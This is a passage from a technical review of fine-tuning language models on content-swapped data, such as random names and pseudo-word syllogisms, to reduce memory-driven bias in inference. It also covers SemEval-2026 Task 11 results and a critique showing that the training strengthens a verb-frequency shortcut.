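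Feder and colleagues consider all data distributions that differ only in how C relates to Y. In one of these, P⊥, C is independent of Y and all values of C are equally common. They prove that the best classifier under P⊥ uses only X*, that it is equally accurate under all the other distributions, and that no classifier has a better worst case. A developer who can't predict how names and labels will correlate in use should therefore train as if they were independent.

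Real training data don't come from P⊥, so Feder and colleagues imagine rewriting each example with every value of C while keeping its label. The classifier h then learns by minimising

average loss = (1 ÷ NK) × Σᵢ Σ_c loss(h(xᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

where N is the number of original examples, K is the number of values that C can take, and xᵢ(c) is example i rewritten with value c. If the rewriting is exact, this average approaches the loss under P⊥ as N grows.

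Suppose K is 3 and the rule is "was assassinated in entails died in". The three versions are about Lincoln in Washington, Steve Jobs in London and Napoleon in Tokyo, all labelled "entails". A classifier that has learned what "assassinated" means has a low loss on all three, while one that relies on memory has a low loss on the Lincoln version and a high loss on the other two.

Rewriting is never perfect, and Feder and colleagues also bound the resulting error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data,

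error under P⊥ ≤ error on the rewritten data + √(log(1/δ) ÷ N) + D + λ

D is the average distance between the rewritten texts and the texts that would really occur with each value of C. λ is the extra error that arises if the best classifier for the rewritten data is not the best one under P⊥. The square-root term contains N, not NK, so three versions of one rule do not count as three rules. Feder and colleagues stress that rewritten examples give the learner the knowledge that a certain feature doesn't matter, rather than "more data" in the ordinary sense.

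D should be small for NLI because a program can replace "Lincoln" with "Steve Jobs" almost exactly, whereas rewriting a medical note as another doctor would have written it is hard. But the bound assumes the labels are correct, and mined rules are often wrong. The causal diagrams also differ, since an illness causes what a doctor writes, while in NLI the sentences determine the label. Feder and colleagues cite a theorem that covers both cases, as long as the attribute does not truly affect the label. A rule that holds for Canada but fails for Switzerland violates that condition because the name affects the label.

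The guarantee is also weaker because Cheng and colleagues fill their rules only with random names. If C stands for whether the hypothesis is attested, nearly all their training data have the same value of C. Under P⊥, by contrast, every value is equally common, and the rewritten data include the original version of each example. Cheng and colleagues' approach is like training the classifier on notes by a single doctor. The classifier can't learn to rely on style, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work on another doctor's notes. Only experiments can show whether the training helps with attested hypotheses.

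A simpler remedy for correlated data is to give each example a weight of P(y)P(c) ÷ P(y, c), so that rare combinations count for more. In the imaginary set above, pairs on which memory and label agree would get a weight of 0.89 and the others 1.14. Feder and colleagues show that weighting needs many more examples when the correlation is strong, because the learner then depends on a few heavily weighted ones. With a correlation as weak as Levy/Holt's, weighting would need almost no extra examples, and it would keep the attested hypotheses that a swap removes.

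Their experiments support the general principle. They selected restaurant reviews so that mentions of food had a correlation of 0.72 with the overall rating. An ordinary classifier's accuracy was 0.85 on the unselected reviews and 0.64 on the selected ones. Weighting raised it to 0.68, and training on reviews that a language model had rewritten to mention food either more or less raised it to 0.75. Simply asking the language model for more reviews gave an accuracy of 0.62, slightly worse than adding none. On medical notes, training with rewritten notes improved a classifier by more than 7 points in precision and 8 points in recall at hospitals whose notes it had not seen. In simulations, imperfect rewriting lowered accuracy, but weighting was the better choice only when the errors were severe.

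All these experiments concern correlations in the training data of fairly small classifiers. Attestation bias comes from pretraining, so fine-tuning has to undo something the model has already learned. Cheng and colleagues test directly whether it can.

### What the training did to the bias

Cheng and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8 to fine-tune the four open models whose bias they had measured, which range from 7 to 70 billion parameters. At test time, each prompt began with four solved examples and a short reason for each answer. One example shows that Google owning YouTube does not imply that Google bought it, since there are other ways to come to own something. The models showed the bias before fine-tuning even though their prompts included this example of a true hypothesis that doesn't follow from its premise.

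The main measure is AttBias on random-premise pairs. Fine-tuning lowered it from 23.12 to 5.99 for Llama-3-8B, a reduction of about three quarters. The comparison method, chain-of-thought prompting, has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. It lowered the score to 13.94 without any training, more than half of the reduction from fine-tuning, but it made every answer longer.

A model can have a low AttBias and still make many mistakes. After fine-tuning, the models answered "entails" for roughly 40% or more of the random-premise pairs with attested hypotheses. Accidental entailments make up only about a tenth of such pairs, so most of these answers were wrong. A model that accepts 40% of the attested hypotheses and has an AttBias of 6 must also accept 34% of the unattested ones. That is a high rate of unsupported answers for a company that wants answers taken only from its rulebook.

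The gap between the two percentages can also narrow because the model accepts fewer attested hypotheses, which is what users want, or because it accepts more unattested ones. Training on the swapped data directly encourages the second change, since nearly all the true entailments in that data have unattested hypotheses. The AttBias score alone can't separate the two effects.

Cheng and colleagues also measured the bias on the Levy/Holt pairs with their original premises, where Llama-3-8B's score fell from 21.32 to 6.08. A flawless model would score above zero on these pairs, because the hypotheses of real entailments are attested slightly more often than the others. In the imaginary set above, 56% of the attested hypotheses and 44% of the unattested ones follow from their premises, so a flawless model would score 12. McKenna and colleagues' counts imply that a flawless model would score at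 least 12 on Levy/Holt using PaLM's judgements of what is attested, and at least 6 using GPT-3.5's. A score of 6.08 is therefore about as low as it should be, if Llama-3-8B's own judgements resemble GPT-3.5's.

The amount of training data also matters, especially for the largest model. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on only 2,000 examples, its results barely changed. Over twelve passes, the model saw 24,000 training examples, against 132,000 with the full set of 11,000. Part of the reason may be that rank 8 gives a large model a smaller proportion of trainable numbers. The 70B model's weight matrices are typically 8,192 numbers wide, twice the width of the 8B model's, so the added matrices have about 0.2% as many numbers as the original ones instead of 0.4%. A program writes the examples, so it is easy to make more, though each one adds computing time.

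### Test sets with swapped names

A model could lose its attestation bias and still be bad at inference, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether their models could tell entailments from non-entailments when memory was no help. They took human-labelled NLI test pairs and swapped the names as McKenna and colleagues had done, using rare names in one version and common names in another. McKenna and colleagues drew their names from the least frequent and the most frequent 5% in a decade of news text.

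Common names are the harder test, as they were for the earlier models. With them, Llama-3-8B's AUC rose from 59.05 to 70.96 after fine-tuning. Guessing scores about 50 when half of the pairs are entailments, as in the one-way part of Levy/Holt. On the rescaled version, where guessing scores 0, the model went from 18 to 42. Fine-tuning more than doubled the model's small lead over guessing, but the model was still far from reliable.

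This result is the best support for the claim that the training teaches something about predicates. A model can't raise its AUC by answering "does not entail" more often, or by accepting everything, because AUC measures only how well it ranks entailments above non-entailments. It also can't rely on memorised facts, since less than 1% of the swapped hypotheses are attested.

However, the swapped test pairs and the training data are both full of odd, false statements about random people and places. Earlier models tended to reject such statements even when they followed from the premise, so some of the gain may come from the model getting used to them rather than reasoning better. If so, the gain would be smaller on ordinary text.

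### Smaller gains on the original sets

The gains were smaller on the original test sets, which use real names. Llama-3-8B hardly improved on SNLI, and Llama-3-70B hardly improved on Levy/Holt.

The independence argument predicts the SNLI result. SNLI's sentences mostly concern unnamed people, so training that only stops a model from relying on memory should help little on that dataset. But the result also limits the case for the method, because a model that had become better at inference in general should have improved on SNLI too. SNLI also tests things absent from the training set, such as whole scenes with several predicates.

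The result for the 70B model is harder for the method's supporters to explain away. Levy/Holt has the same form as the training data, and the three smaller models improved on it. Llama-3-70B had the lowest AttBias of the four before training (19.2), so it had the least to gain. With only one large model, Cheng and colleagues can't show whether the benefit keeps shrinking as models grow. This is the most important open question about the method for the best models of late 2026, which are far stronger than any of the four.

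### The shuffled rules and a missing control

Models trained on the control set with shuffled predicates stayed close to chance. That set provides just as much practice with the question format and just as much repeated exposure to false statements, so neither can explain the gains.

The control is less useful for measuring how much the correct rules add. The untrained models were well above chance, so training on shuffled rules must have damaged an ability they already had, which is unsurprising after twelve passes through examples that teach wrong meanings. The AUC figures above use the untrained model as the comparison, which gives a fairer picture of the gain.

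Shuffling also destroys every other regularity in how the predicates pair up, so another explanation is possible. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, later found that in the training set, entailments tend to have the more common predicate in the hypothesis, while non-entailments tend to have it in the premise. This cue survives swapping the names but not shuffling the predicates. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on two ordinary NLI datasets, MNLI and RTE, and neither raised its AUC on Levy/Holt. So not all NLI training would have done as well. But MNLI and RTE differ from the entailment-graph data in much more than the names they contain. Their sentences are longer, and many pairs depend on something other than a single predicate.

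The experiments lack a control that trains on the same rules with their original names. For example, one version of the training data could use Lincoln and Washington, as in the news articles, to illustrate the rule that being assassinated in a place entails dying there, and another could use Steve Jobs and London. If both versions reduced the bias equally, the benefit would come from practice with predicates, and swapping the names would be unnecessary. The table of label against memory gives some reason to expect a modest difference, since memory already fails on 44% of the original pairs. The experiments show that the method as a whole works on smaller models, but not that the random names are responsible.

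### Which result is the stronger evidence

The test's design weakens what looks like the most impressive result, the drop in AttBias from 23.12 to 5.99. The test's pairs and the negative training examples both come from replacing one predicate with another, so a model could learn to recognise randomly paired predicates and answer "does not entail" without learning much about what follows from what.

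Such a skill would lower AttBias even if the model relied on memory as much as ever in the remaining cases. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 40% of the attested hypotheses and 17% of the others, a gap of 23 points. If it learned to spot half of the random pairs, whether or not their hypotheses were attested, the rates would fall to 20% and 8.5% and the gap to 11.5 points. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this skill does not fully explain the drop in AttBias, because models good at spotting random pairs would not still accept 40% of those with attested hypotheses. The drop on the original Levy/Holt pairs answers the objection better, since those pairs contain no replaced predicates and the score fell by almost as much.

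The swapped-name test is stronger evidence than the random-premise test that the models have become better at inference. Its predicates come from the original dataset and people labelled its examples, so detecting random pairings doesn't help. It also includes true entailments, which the random-premise test deliberately leaves out. A model that always answered "does not entail" would make no errors on random premises but would do no better than guessing on the swapped names.

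The original pairs are the better test of whether the models rely less on memory, because the swapped-name test removes nearly everything a model could remember. The most useful measurement would be accuracy on original pairs whose hypothesis is true but doesn't follow from the premise, such as "Google owns YouTube, so Google bought YouTube", because these are the cases in which a user gets a confident answer that the document doesn't support.

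## The case for: syllogisms with invented words and symbols

Some labels are wrong when models train on everyday statements, because some of the mined rules are false. Syllogisms avoid this problem because their labels follow from their form. Fine-tuning on syllogisms with invented words has produced much larger gains than Cheng and colleagues achieved, but syllogisms are a far narrower kind of inference than the entailments in ordinary text.

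### Mood, figure and "nothing follows"

Logicians abbreviate the four forms of statement with letters: A for "all X are Y", E for "no X are Y", I for "some X are Y" and O for "some X are not Y". The letters of the premises make up the mood, and the order of the terms is the figure. The premises share a term, b, and the conclusion relates the other two, a and c. The examples in the table all have the mood AA and differ only in figure. The last column shows how often people found a correct answer for each form, according to a review of six studies that Bertolazzi and colleagues use as their human benchmark.

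| Figure | Order of terms | Example | What follows | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a–b, b–c | All labradors are dogs. All dogs are mammals. | All labradors are mammals | 88% |
| 2 | b–a, c–b | All dogs are mammals. All labradors are dogs. | All labradors are mammals | 54% |
| 3 | a–b, c–b | All labradors are mammals. All dogs are mammals. | Nothing | 31% |
| 4 | b–a, b–c | All dogs are mammals. All dogs are canines. | Some mammals are canines | 16% |

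The first two rows are the same inference with the premises in opposite order, yet people did much worse on the second. In figure 3, "all labradors are dogs" doesn't follow from the premises, but it is tempting because it is true. If we replace "labradors" with "cats", both premises stay true and the conclusion becomes false. The correct answer is "Nothing follows", which both people and models tend not to give.

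The 64 premise pairs in Bertolazzi and colleagues' training set are the combinations of mood and figure, and 27 of them lead to a conclusion. Logic textbooks list 256 forms, 24 of them valid, because they include the form of the conclusion in the mood. Each of the 64 pairs can go with eight conclusions, which makes 512 combinations, 48 of them valid. These numbers are double the textbook ones because they count every syllogism once for each order of the premises. Both counts assume that the things named exist. If there were no dogs, the premises in figure 4 would not prove that some mammals are canines.

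The same form can lead to a believable or an unbelievable conclusion. If all labradors are dogs and no dogs are cats, then no labradors are cats. Replacing "cats" with "canines" gives the conclusion that no labradors are canines.

### Training on pseudo-words

Bertolazzi and colleagues built their tests from 30 real nouns in ten chains, such as siameses, cats and felines. One set has 640 syllogisms that agree with world knowledge, ten for each premise pair. The other has 270 valid syllogisms whose conclusions are false. The invalid premise pairs have no unbelievable versions because no conclusion follows from them.

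The main model was Llama-3-8B without instruction training. When asked to reason step by step, it chose "Nothing follows" for fewer than 1% of the invalid pairs, compared with 41% for people. Instruction training raised the model's rate to 30%, and the instruction-trained 70-billion-parameter version reached only 33%.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that Llama-3-8B was copying the "atmosphere" of the premises, a habit psychologists first proposed for people in 1935. A reasoner with this habit gives a negative conclusion if either premise is negative and a "some" conclusion if either premise says "some". It draws an "all" conclusion from two "all" premises, whether or not one follows, and never answers "Nothing follows". This rule predicted 83% of the model's mistakes on invalid pairs and 92% of its correct answers on valid ones.

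The researchers then compared two remedies that use pseudo-words. In one, they put five solved examples in the prompt, drawn either from other premise pairs or from the same pair as the question. In the other, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA at rank 32 for 100 passes through the 64 pairs, or 6,400 examples. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs for the two remedies.

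| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt only | 70.74 | 52.59 | 0.83 |
| Five examples from other pairs | 67.53 | 62.96 | 1.85 |
| Five examples from the same pair | 77.16 | 73.09 | 1.39 |
| Fine-tuned on pseudo-words | 94.94 | 99.38 | 97.13 |

Fine-tuning almost doubled accuracy on the unbelievable syllogisms and taught the model to recognise invalid pairs, although the model saw no real nouns during training. The examples in the prompt did not help with invalid pairs. Even when all five examples had the same form as the question and the answer "Nothing follows", the model hardly ever gave that answer.

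Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect as the relative change in accuracy from believable to unbelievable valid syllogisms. For Llama-3-8B before training, they report −10.44% in one table and −25.66% in another, although both tables list the same accuracies. The second value is correct, since (52.59 − 70.74) ÷ 70.74 = −25.66%.

The correction makes prompting look better. Measured against the true starting point, five examples in the prompt cut the content effect from about 26% to between 5% and 7%. Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage on a second measure, how often the model offered a believable conclusion when the correct one was unbelievable. The untrained model did this 22% of the time. With examples in the prompt, the rate was 23% or 39%, depending on the kind of example, and after fine-tuning it was 4%.

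### Answers that contradict themselves

The scoring in these experiments is lenient because each model could write two or three conclusions, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if any one of them followed from the premises. A model could therefore score well by listing alternatives.

After fine-tuning, only 0.3% of Llama-3-8B's answers contained a contradiction. Fine-tuning the much smaller Pythia-1.4B raised its accuracy on the believable set from 14% to 93%, but it also raised the share of its answers that contradicted themselves from 19% to 74%. Nearly all of these contradictory answers included "Nothing follows" alongside a definite conclusion.

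Counting only the first conclusion is a stricter and fairer measure. In each model's best run, fine-tuned Pythia got 63% of the valid believable syllogisms right, and Llama-3-8B got 81%. Llama still made large gains on the harder cases, with its first answer right for 90% of the unbelievable valid syllogisms, up from 57%, and for nearly all of the invalid pairs, up from 1%. It now scored nine points lower on believable conclusions than on unbelievable ones. This might be a small content effect in the opposite direction, or chance, since results varied by several points between training runs.

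### Longer chains

All 64 premise pairs appear in the training data, so a model could memorise the answer for each pair. Since those answers don't depend on the nouns, memorising them would overcome the content effect without teaching the model what "all" and "some" mean. To find out how far the skill extends, Bertolazzi and colleagues tested the models on chains with more premises than any in the training data.

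They made the chains by splitting "all" premises. "All zorps are flims" becomes "all zorps are blents" and "all blents are flims", which together imply the original premise. A second split brings the total to four premises. The test covers the 28 pairs that contain at least one "all" premise, and every noun is a new pseudo-word. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Two premises | Three premises | Four premises |
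|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, step-by-step prompt only | 44.64 | 39.64 | 31.79 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.05 | 94.17 | 85.36 |
| Pythia-1.4B, step-by-step prompt only | 18.21 | 11.07 | 7.86 |
| Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned | 83.33 | 67.14 | 53.57 |

Llama-3-8B's 85% accuracy on chains of four premises suggests that it learned something more general than 64 memorised answers, since a model with only those would have no stored answer for such chains. But reliable rules would give a higher accuracy. If the model combined two premises at a time and got each step right 99.05% of the time, it would solve 97% of the four-premise chains, which take three steps.

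Bertolazzi and colleagues say they cannot exclude a sophisticated form of pattern matching. Their main evidence is that extra premises reduced accuracy more after fine-tuning than under any other method. For Llama-3-8B this is weak evidence, because the model without fine-tuning lost almost as many points (12.9 against 13.7) from a much lower starting accuracy. Pythia's 30-point loss is more worrying.

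The experiment also lacks a version of the training data with real words, so we can't tell whether the pseudo-words were necessary or whether 6,400 correctly labelled syllogisms of any kind would have worked. The researchers suggest trying random real words and leave open whether the skill transfers to richer language. Their test questions have the same short sentences and the same nine options as the training data.

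### The SemEval-2026 competition

A larger comparison came in January 2026, when SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, ran Task 11 on the content effect. Its organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, each labelled for validity and for whether its content is plausible. The wording is more varied than in Bertolazzi and colleagues' test. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the correct validity label is "invalid".

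There were four subtasks. In the first, systems judged whether English syllogisms were valid. The second added irrelevant premises, and systems also had to pick out the relevant ones. The third repeated the first in twelve languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, and the fourth combined the irrelevant premises with the twelve languages. The training data were in English only, but teams could add their own.

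The ranking score for the first and third subtasks is

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

with both quantities in percentage points. To calculate the content effect, the organisers divide the syllogisms into four groups: valid and plausible, valid and implausible, invalid and plausible, and invalid and implausible. They take the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid items, once among the plausible ones and once among the implausible ones. They also take the difference between plausible and implausible items, once among the valid ones and once among the invalid ones. The content effect is the average size of these four differences.

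Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, came closest to the content-swapped data approach. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replace the real-world entities. In the first subtask, the model got 96.34% of the test items right and had a content effect of 2.15, which gives a score of 96.34 ÷ (1 + ln(1 + 2.15)) = 44.86.

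Li and colleagues judged direct fine-tuning on placeholder data more robust than the alternatives they tried: different prompts, a majority vote over several answers, structured step-by-step reasoning, contrastive decoding (which adjusts each prediction by comparing it with a second one), and DPO (which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers). These results fit Bertolazzi and colleagues' finding that examples in a prompt achieve less than fine-tuning.

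Finally, they combined their model with a strong commercial one that scored 99.48% by itself, with one mistake. The fine-tuned model corrected this mistake, so the merged answers were all correct. This is less impressive than it looks, because the fine-tuned model had made seven mistakes on the 191 items and so probably disagreed with the commercial model on several others where the commercial model was right. Following the fine-tuned model everywhere would have lowered accuracy to 96.34%, so a merge like this is only useful with a dependable rule for when to trust that model.

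### What the score rewards and hides

The formula heavily penalises even a tiny content effect. Suppose a system gets one of the 191 test items wrong. Each of the four groups has about 48 items, so the accuracy of one group drops by about two points. That group appears in two of the four differences, so the content effect is about 1.06 and the score falls from 100 to 57.68, even though a single wrong answer can't show that a system is biased.

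Mistakes lower the score much less when they fall evenly across the groups. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the leaderboard, in which a system with four mistakes and a content effect of 0.02 scored 95.81, while two systems with one mistake each scored 57.68. A system that guessed at random and happened to get exactly half of each group right would score 50, more than the 44.86 that Li and colleagues' model scored with seven mistakes.

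*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* shows how much of the content effect is noise. Because the organisers average the sizes of differences, chance variations add up instead of cancelling. For a system with no bias at all, accuracy a (as a fraction) and N items per group, the expected content effect is approximately

200 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ πN)

At an accuracy of 0.9634 with 48 items per group, a model whose errors had nothing to do with content would have a measured content effect of about 3.1. Li and colleagues' model had an effect of 2.15, which is in line with that, but the test is too small to rule out a modest bias. The same paper compares the submissions to the first subtask with simulated unbiased systems, and only four had a content effect significantly different from chance. A larger test set would help only in part, since even with 1,000 items a single mistake would lower a perfect system's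 score by more than 15 points.

A small content effect can also largely offset low accuracy in a model's score. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Flan-T5, a Google model with fewer than a billion parameters, on ordinary English and on several logical notations. One version was right on 93.19% of the test items and had a content effect of 9.57, for a score of 27.74. Another was right on only 66.49% but had a content effect of 3.50, for a score of 26.54, about one point worse.

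The term "content effect" is also misleading here. A system that answers "valid" to everything is 100% accurate on both valid groups and 0% accurate on both invalid ones. Plausibility doesn't affect its answers, but the formula gives it a content effect of 50. Half of the measure therefore reflects a general bias towards "valid" or "invalid". That bias is worth measuring, since a system that always answers "valid" is useless, but researchers who want to know whether a model relies on memory need the two halves reported separately.

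### Rules that generate the data, and a loss for the worst-off group

Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) describe the most elaborate trained system in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. They used versions of DeBERTa, a language model that classifies text instead of generating it, most of which had already been trained on NLI. A program generated syllogisms from all 256 forms, increasing the training set from 960 examples to 23,524 for the first subtask and 388,992 for the third.

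The program takes its nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words in chains from specific to general, such as car, vehicle and artefact. Keeping the order of a chain gives plausible syllogisms, and mixing chains gives implausible ones. Other examples contain gibberish or letters instead of nouns. The program also makes simple sentences more elaborate, so "all x are y" might become "every x is, without exception, a y". For other languages, software translates only the nouns, and the program puts them into sentence templates written for each language. This prevents the software from changing "no" or "some".

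Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, and a model can do well on average while failing on one kind of example. Shaikh and colleagues therefore added a method that gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. They used the four groups from the competition and two groups of symbolic examples. After each step, the weight of each group changes according to

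new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × the group's loss)

where η sets how quickly the weights move. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and η is 1. After one step, the weights are 35% and 65%, so the next step of training concentrates on the second group. If the model improves there, the weights stop diverging.

The loss has two other terms. The first approximates the competition's content effect using the model's confidence instead of its yes-or-no verdicts, because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The second penalises the model for answering a simple syllogism and its elaborate rewording differently. Training phases in the first term and the group weighting only after the first pass, so that the model learns some logic before it is trained to be even-handed.

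The results only partly support the special loss. In the first subtask, every version scored 100, including one trained on the generated data in the ordinary way, so the data alone were enough. In the second subtask, ordinary training scored 45.99, and adding the group weighting and the bias term lowered this to 36.42. Also adding the rewording term raised it to 57.53, and a larger model with the same loss scored 100. The first three versions' scores differ widely even though they made only two, four and one mistakes about validity, respectively, among 190 items.

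The best evidence for a bias-aware loss comes from the third subtask, which covers twelve languages. Ordinary training reached 91.15% accuracy with a content effect of 8.29. Adding the bias term alone raised accuracy to 98.96% and cut the content effect to 1.04. Mistakes fell from about 17 to 2, a drop too large to be luck. When Shaikh and colleagues also added examples from HANS, a dataset designed to expose the word-overlap shortcut, the model made no mistakes.

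The fourth subtask was much harder, and the team finished sixth with 89.06% accuracy. When they later translated the test items into English, the score of a model trained with the bias term rose from 25.98 to 41.43, so much of the remaining difficulty came from reading premises in other languages.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested whether the symbols matter, which Bertolazzi and colleagues had not done. They conclude that models trained with symbolic examples consistently outperform those trained without them. In the third subtask, the full loss scored 58.05 with symbols and 46.30 without, but this is a difference of only two test items. With the bias term alone, the version without symbols made one fewer mistake. Real nouns may work as well as invented ones if the training data contain as many implausible syllogisms as plausible ones, because memory doesn't predict the label either way.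 The competition results are too close to perfect to settle this.

### Where symbols help less

Abi Akl and colleagues went further than replacing nouns with placeholders and had ChatGPT translate whole syllogisms into formal logic. Flan-T5-large reached 90.05% accuracy after training on the English versions. After training on first-order logic alone, it reached 61.25%, with a content effect of 31.25, more than three times that of the English version. Presumably, a small model has seen too little formal logic in pretraining to learn a new notation from about a thousand examples. Combining logic with English did no better than English alone, except in models already trained on another logic dataset. In those models, the combination slightly lowered the content effect but also lowered accuracy.

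*AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) combined symbolic abstraction with distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by another model, and used a language model to improve the prompt. The best result came from Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 31.16 on held-out training data. Llama 3.1 scored 31.01 with the same method, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one model.

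In a related approach, *Thinking in Schemas* (2026) has a model first deduce the logical form from the premises and then apply it to the actual statements. Large models can follow this procedure from examples in the prompt, while smaller ones learn it by fine-tuning on worked solutions. Accuracy rose and the content effect fell in both cases. Unlike placeholder training, this method leaves the nouns in the question, so the model must abstract from them itself.

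Strong models now need little of this training. Muhamad and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash with only a prompt, as a baseline for a system that reduces each syllogism to its form and looks it up in a list of the 24 valid ones. Gemini got 98.43% right with a score of 45.74, slightly above Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model. So on short syllogisms, the practical case for training applies mainly to small and cheap models.

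### Learning the competition's conventions

A system can reason correctly and still lose points when labels are wrong. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a system that translates syllogisms into formal logic for a theorem prover. Ten of its 21 errors on 500 training examples came from incorrect labels. In one of these, the premises say that all animals are flightless and that all birds are animals. The conclusion that no birds can fly follows, but the label is "invalid". The organisers seem to have corrected such mistakes in the test set.

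Another nine of the 21 errors came from differences between ordinary logic and the competition's rules, as did six of the entry's ten errors on the test set. In one of the nine training examples, the premises are that no birds are fish and that every bird is an animal, and the conclusion is that some animals are birds. This follows from the second premise if birds exist, which the competition assumes. But the official answer is "invalid", because "birds" appears in both premises and the conclusion, which breaks the textbook definition of a syllogism.

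Muhamad and colleagues count the same pattern against Gemini 3 Flash. The model accepted "some vehicles are bikes" after the premises "no bikes are cars" and "all bikes are vehicles", which they attribute to the conclusion's plausibility. But the conclusion follows if bikes exist, so the answer may reflect correct reasoning under a different convention. A fine-tuned model can learn the convention from the training examples, while a prompted one has to guess it. Part of trained systems' advantage on such a benchmark may therefore come from learning its convention for labelling borderline cases.

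## The case against: a different shortcut is learned

Critics of content-swapped data argue that it replaces one shortcut with another. Swapping the names leaves every other cue in place, and fine-tuning strengthens any cue that predicts the label. In the entailment-graph data, the main suspected shortcut is verb frequency. Cheng, Wang and Steedman measured this effect in May 2025, two months after the release of the training set, which all three had helped build.

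### Verb frequency in the training data

Frequency bias is the tendency to answer "entails" when the hypothesis has a more common predicate than the premise. To test whether the training data encourage this bias, the three researchers looked up the verbs' frequencies in WordFreq, a library that combines word counts from several kinds of text, and averaged them separately for premises and hypotheses. The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios in the table matter.

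| Dataset | Entails: premise | Entails: hypothesis | Does not entail: premise | Does not entail: hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graphs | 36.05 | 209.1 | 109.35 | 32.84 |
| Levy/Holt | 9.97 | 24.29 | 8.38 | 6.53 |
| RTE | 60.89 | 62.24 | 73.01 | 60.09 |
| MNLI | 69.30 | 72.71 | 69.10 | 65.80 |

In the entailment-graph data, the verbs in the hypothesis of a true entailment are on average 5.8 times as common as those in the premise. In the negative pairs, the premise verbs are 3.3 times as common as the hypothesis verbs. A model could therefore label many of the training pairs by comparing verb frequencies. In MNLI, an ordinary crowdsourced dataset, the averages differ by only 5% in each direction, so the data designed to remove one shortcut contains a much stronger frequency cue. However, a few very common verbs can dominate an average, and the table doesn't show what share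 of the pairs fit the pattern.

The reversal among the negatives is surprising because Cheng and colleagues describe making negatives by replacing one predicate with another of the same type. If they had replaced only the hypothesis predicate, the premises should still average about 36, and if they had replaced only the premise predicate, the hypotheses should still average about 209, but neither is true. Perhaps some negatives are true rules reversed, with "died in" as the premise and "was assassinated in" as the hypothesis. Such pairs teach a model that entailment has a direction, but they also strengthen the frequency cue, because a reversed rule usually has a common verb in the premise and a rare one in the hypothesis.

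Models also acquire a frequency bias in pretraining, which McKenna and colleagues found in models not trained on inference. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a general mathematical account of such biases. A model may follow an association that is much more frequent in the pretraining text even when the prompt supports a rarer one.

### Where the gains fall

Word frequency usually agrees with entailment, but not always. "Anna whispered to Tom" entails "Anna talked to Tom", and "talked" is the more common verb, so the frequency cue gives the right answer. "Anna bought a painting" entails "Anna acquired a painting", but "acquired" is the rarer verb, so the cue gives the wrong answer. The cue also wrongly predicts that "Anna acquired a painting" entails "Anna bought a painting", when she may have inherited it.

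Cheng, Wang and Steedman divided the one-way part of Levy/Holt into pairs that fit the cue and pairs that contradict it. Each pair falls in the same group as its reverse. A model that only compared verb frequencies would therefore label every pair in the first group correctly and every pair in the second wrongly. The table gives AUC before and after fine-tuning on the entailment-graph data.

| Model | Fits the cue: before | After | Change | Defies the cue: before | After | Change |
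|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.00 | 85.20 | +11.20 | 61.74 | 62.50 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73.51 | 80.80 | +7.29 | 64.99 | 62.18 | −2.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.31 | 83.61 | +18.30 | 57.23 | 58.79 | +1.56 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.25 | 85.25 | +1.00 | 70.55 | 69.67 | −0.88 |

Pairs that fit the cue improve by an average of 9.4 points, while pairs that go against it get worse by an average of 0.3. So nearly all the improvement on Levy/Holt comes from pairs that could have been labelled correctly by counting words. If a contract says that a firm acquired a warehouse and a user asks whether the firm bought it, these results give no reason to expect a better answer after the training.

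The test with swapped names has the same problem, because its pairs keep their original verbs and so keep the frequency cue. Cheng, Wang and Steedman did not split that version of the data.

The models may still have learned something besides frequency, even though their results on the defying pairs were flat. A model that had only come to rely more on frequency should have got worse on those pairs. Suppose that a better understanding of predicates raises the score by the same amount in both groups, while a greater reliance on frequency lowers it on the defying pairs and raises it equally on the others. For Llama-3-8B, understanding would then account for (11.20 + 0.76) ÷ 2, or about 6 points, and frequency for (11.20 − 0.76) ÷ 2, or about 5. The same calculation gives 10 and 8 points for Mistral-7B, and 2 and 5 for the DeepSeek model. AUC may not add up this neatly, but the estimate shows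 how a real improvement could be hidden on the defying pairs. On this reading, the gains on Levy/Holt are partly real, but considerably smaller than they look.

The models' mistakes suggest that they relied more on frequency after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the hypothesis still had the more common verbs, on average, in the true entailments that the models failed to recognise. After fine-tuning, the premise had the more common verbs in the missed entailments of all four models. For Llama-3-70B, the average verb frequencies in missed entailments were 24.66 for the premise and 39.15 for the hypothesis before fine-tuning, and 23.60 and 16.02 after it. The largest model missed a different kind of entailment after fine-tuning, although its score hardly changed.

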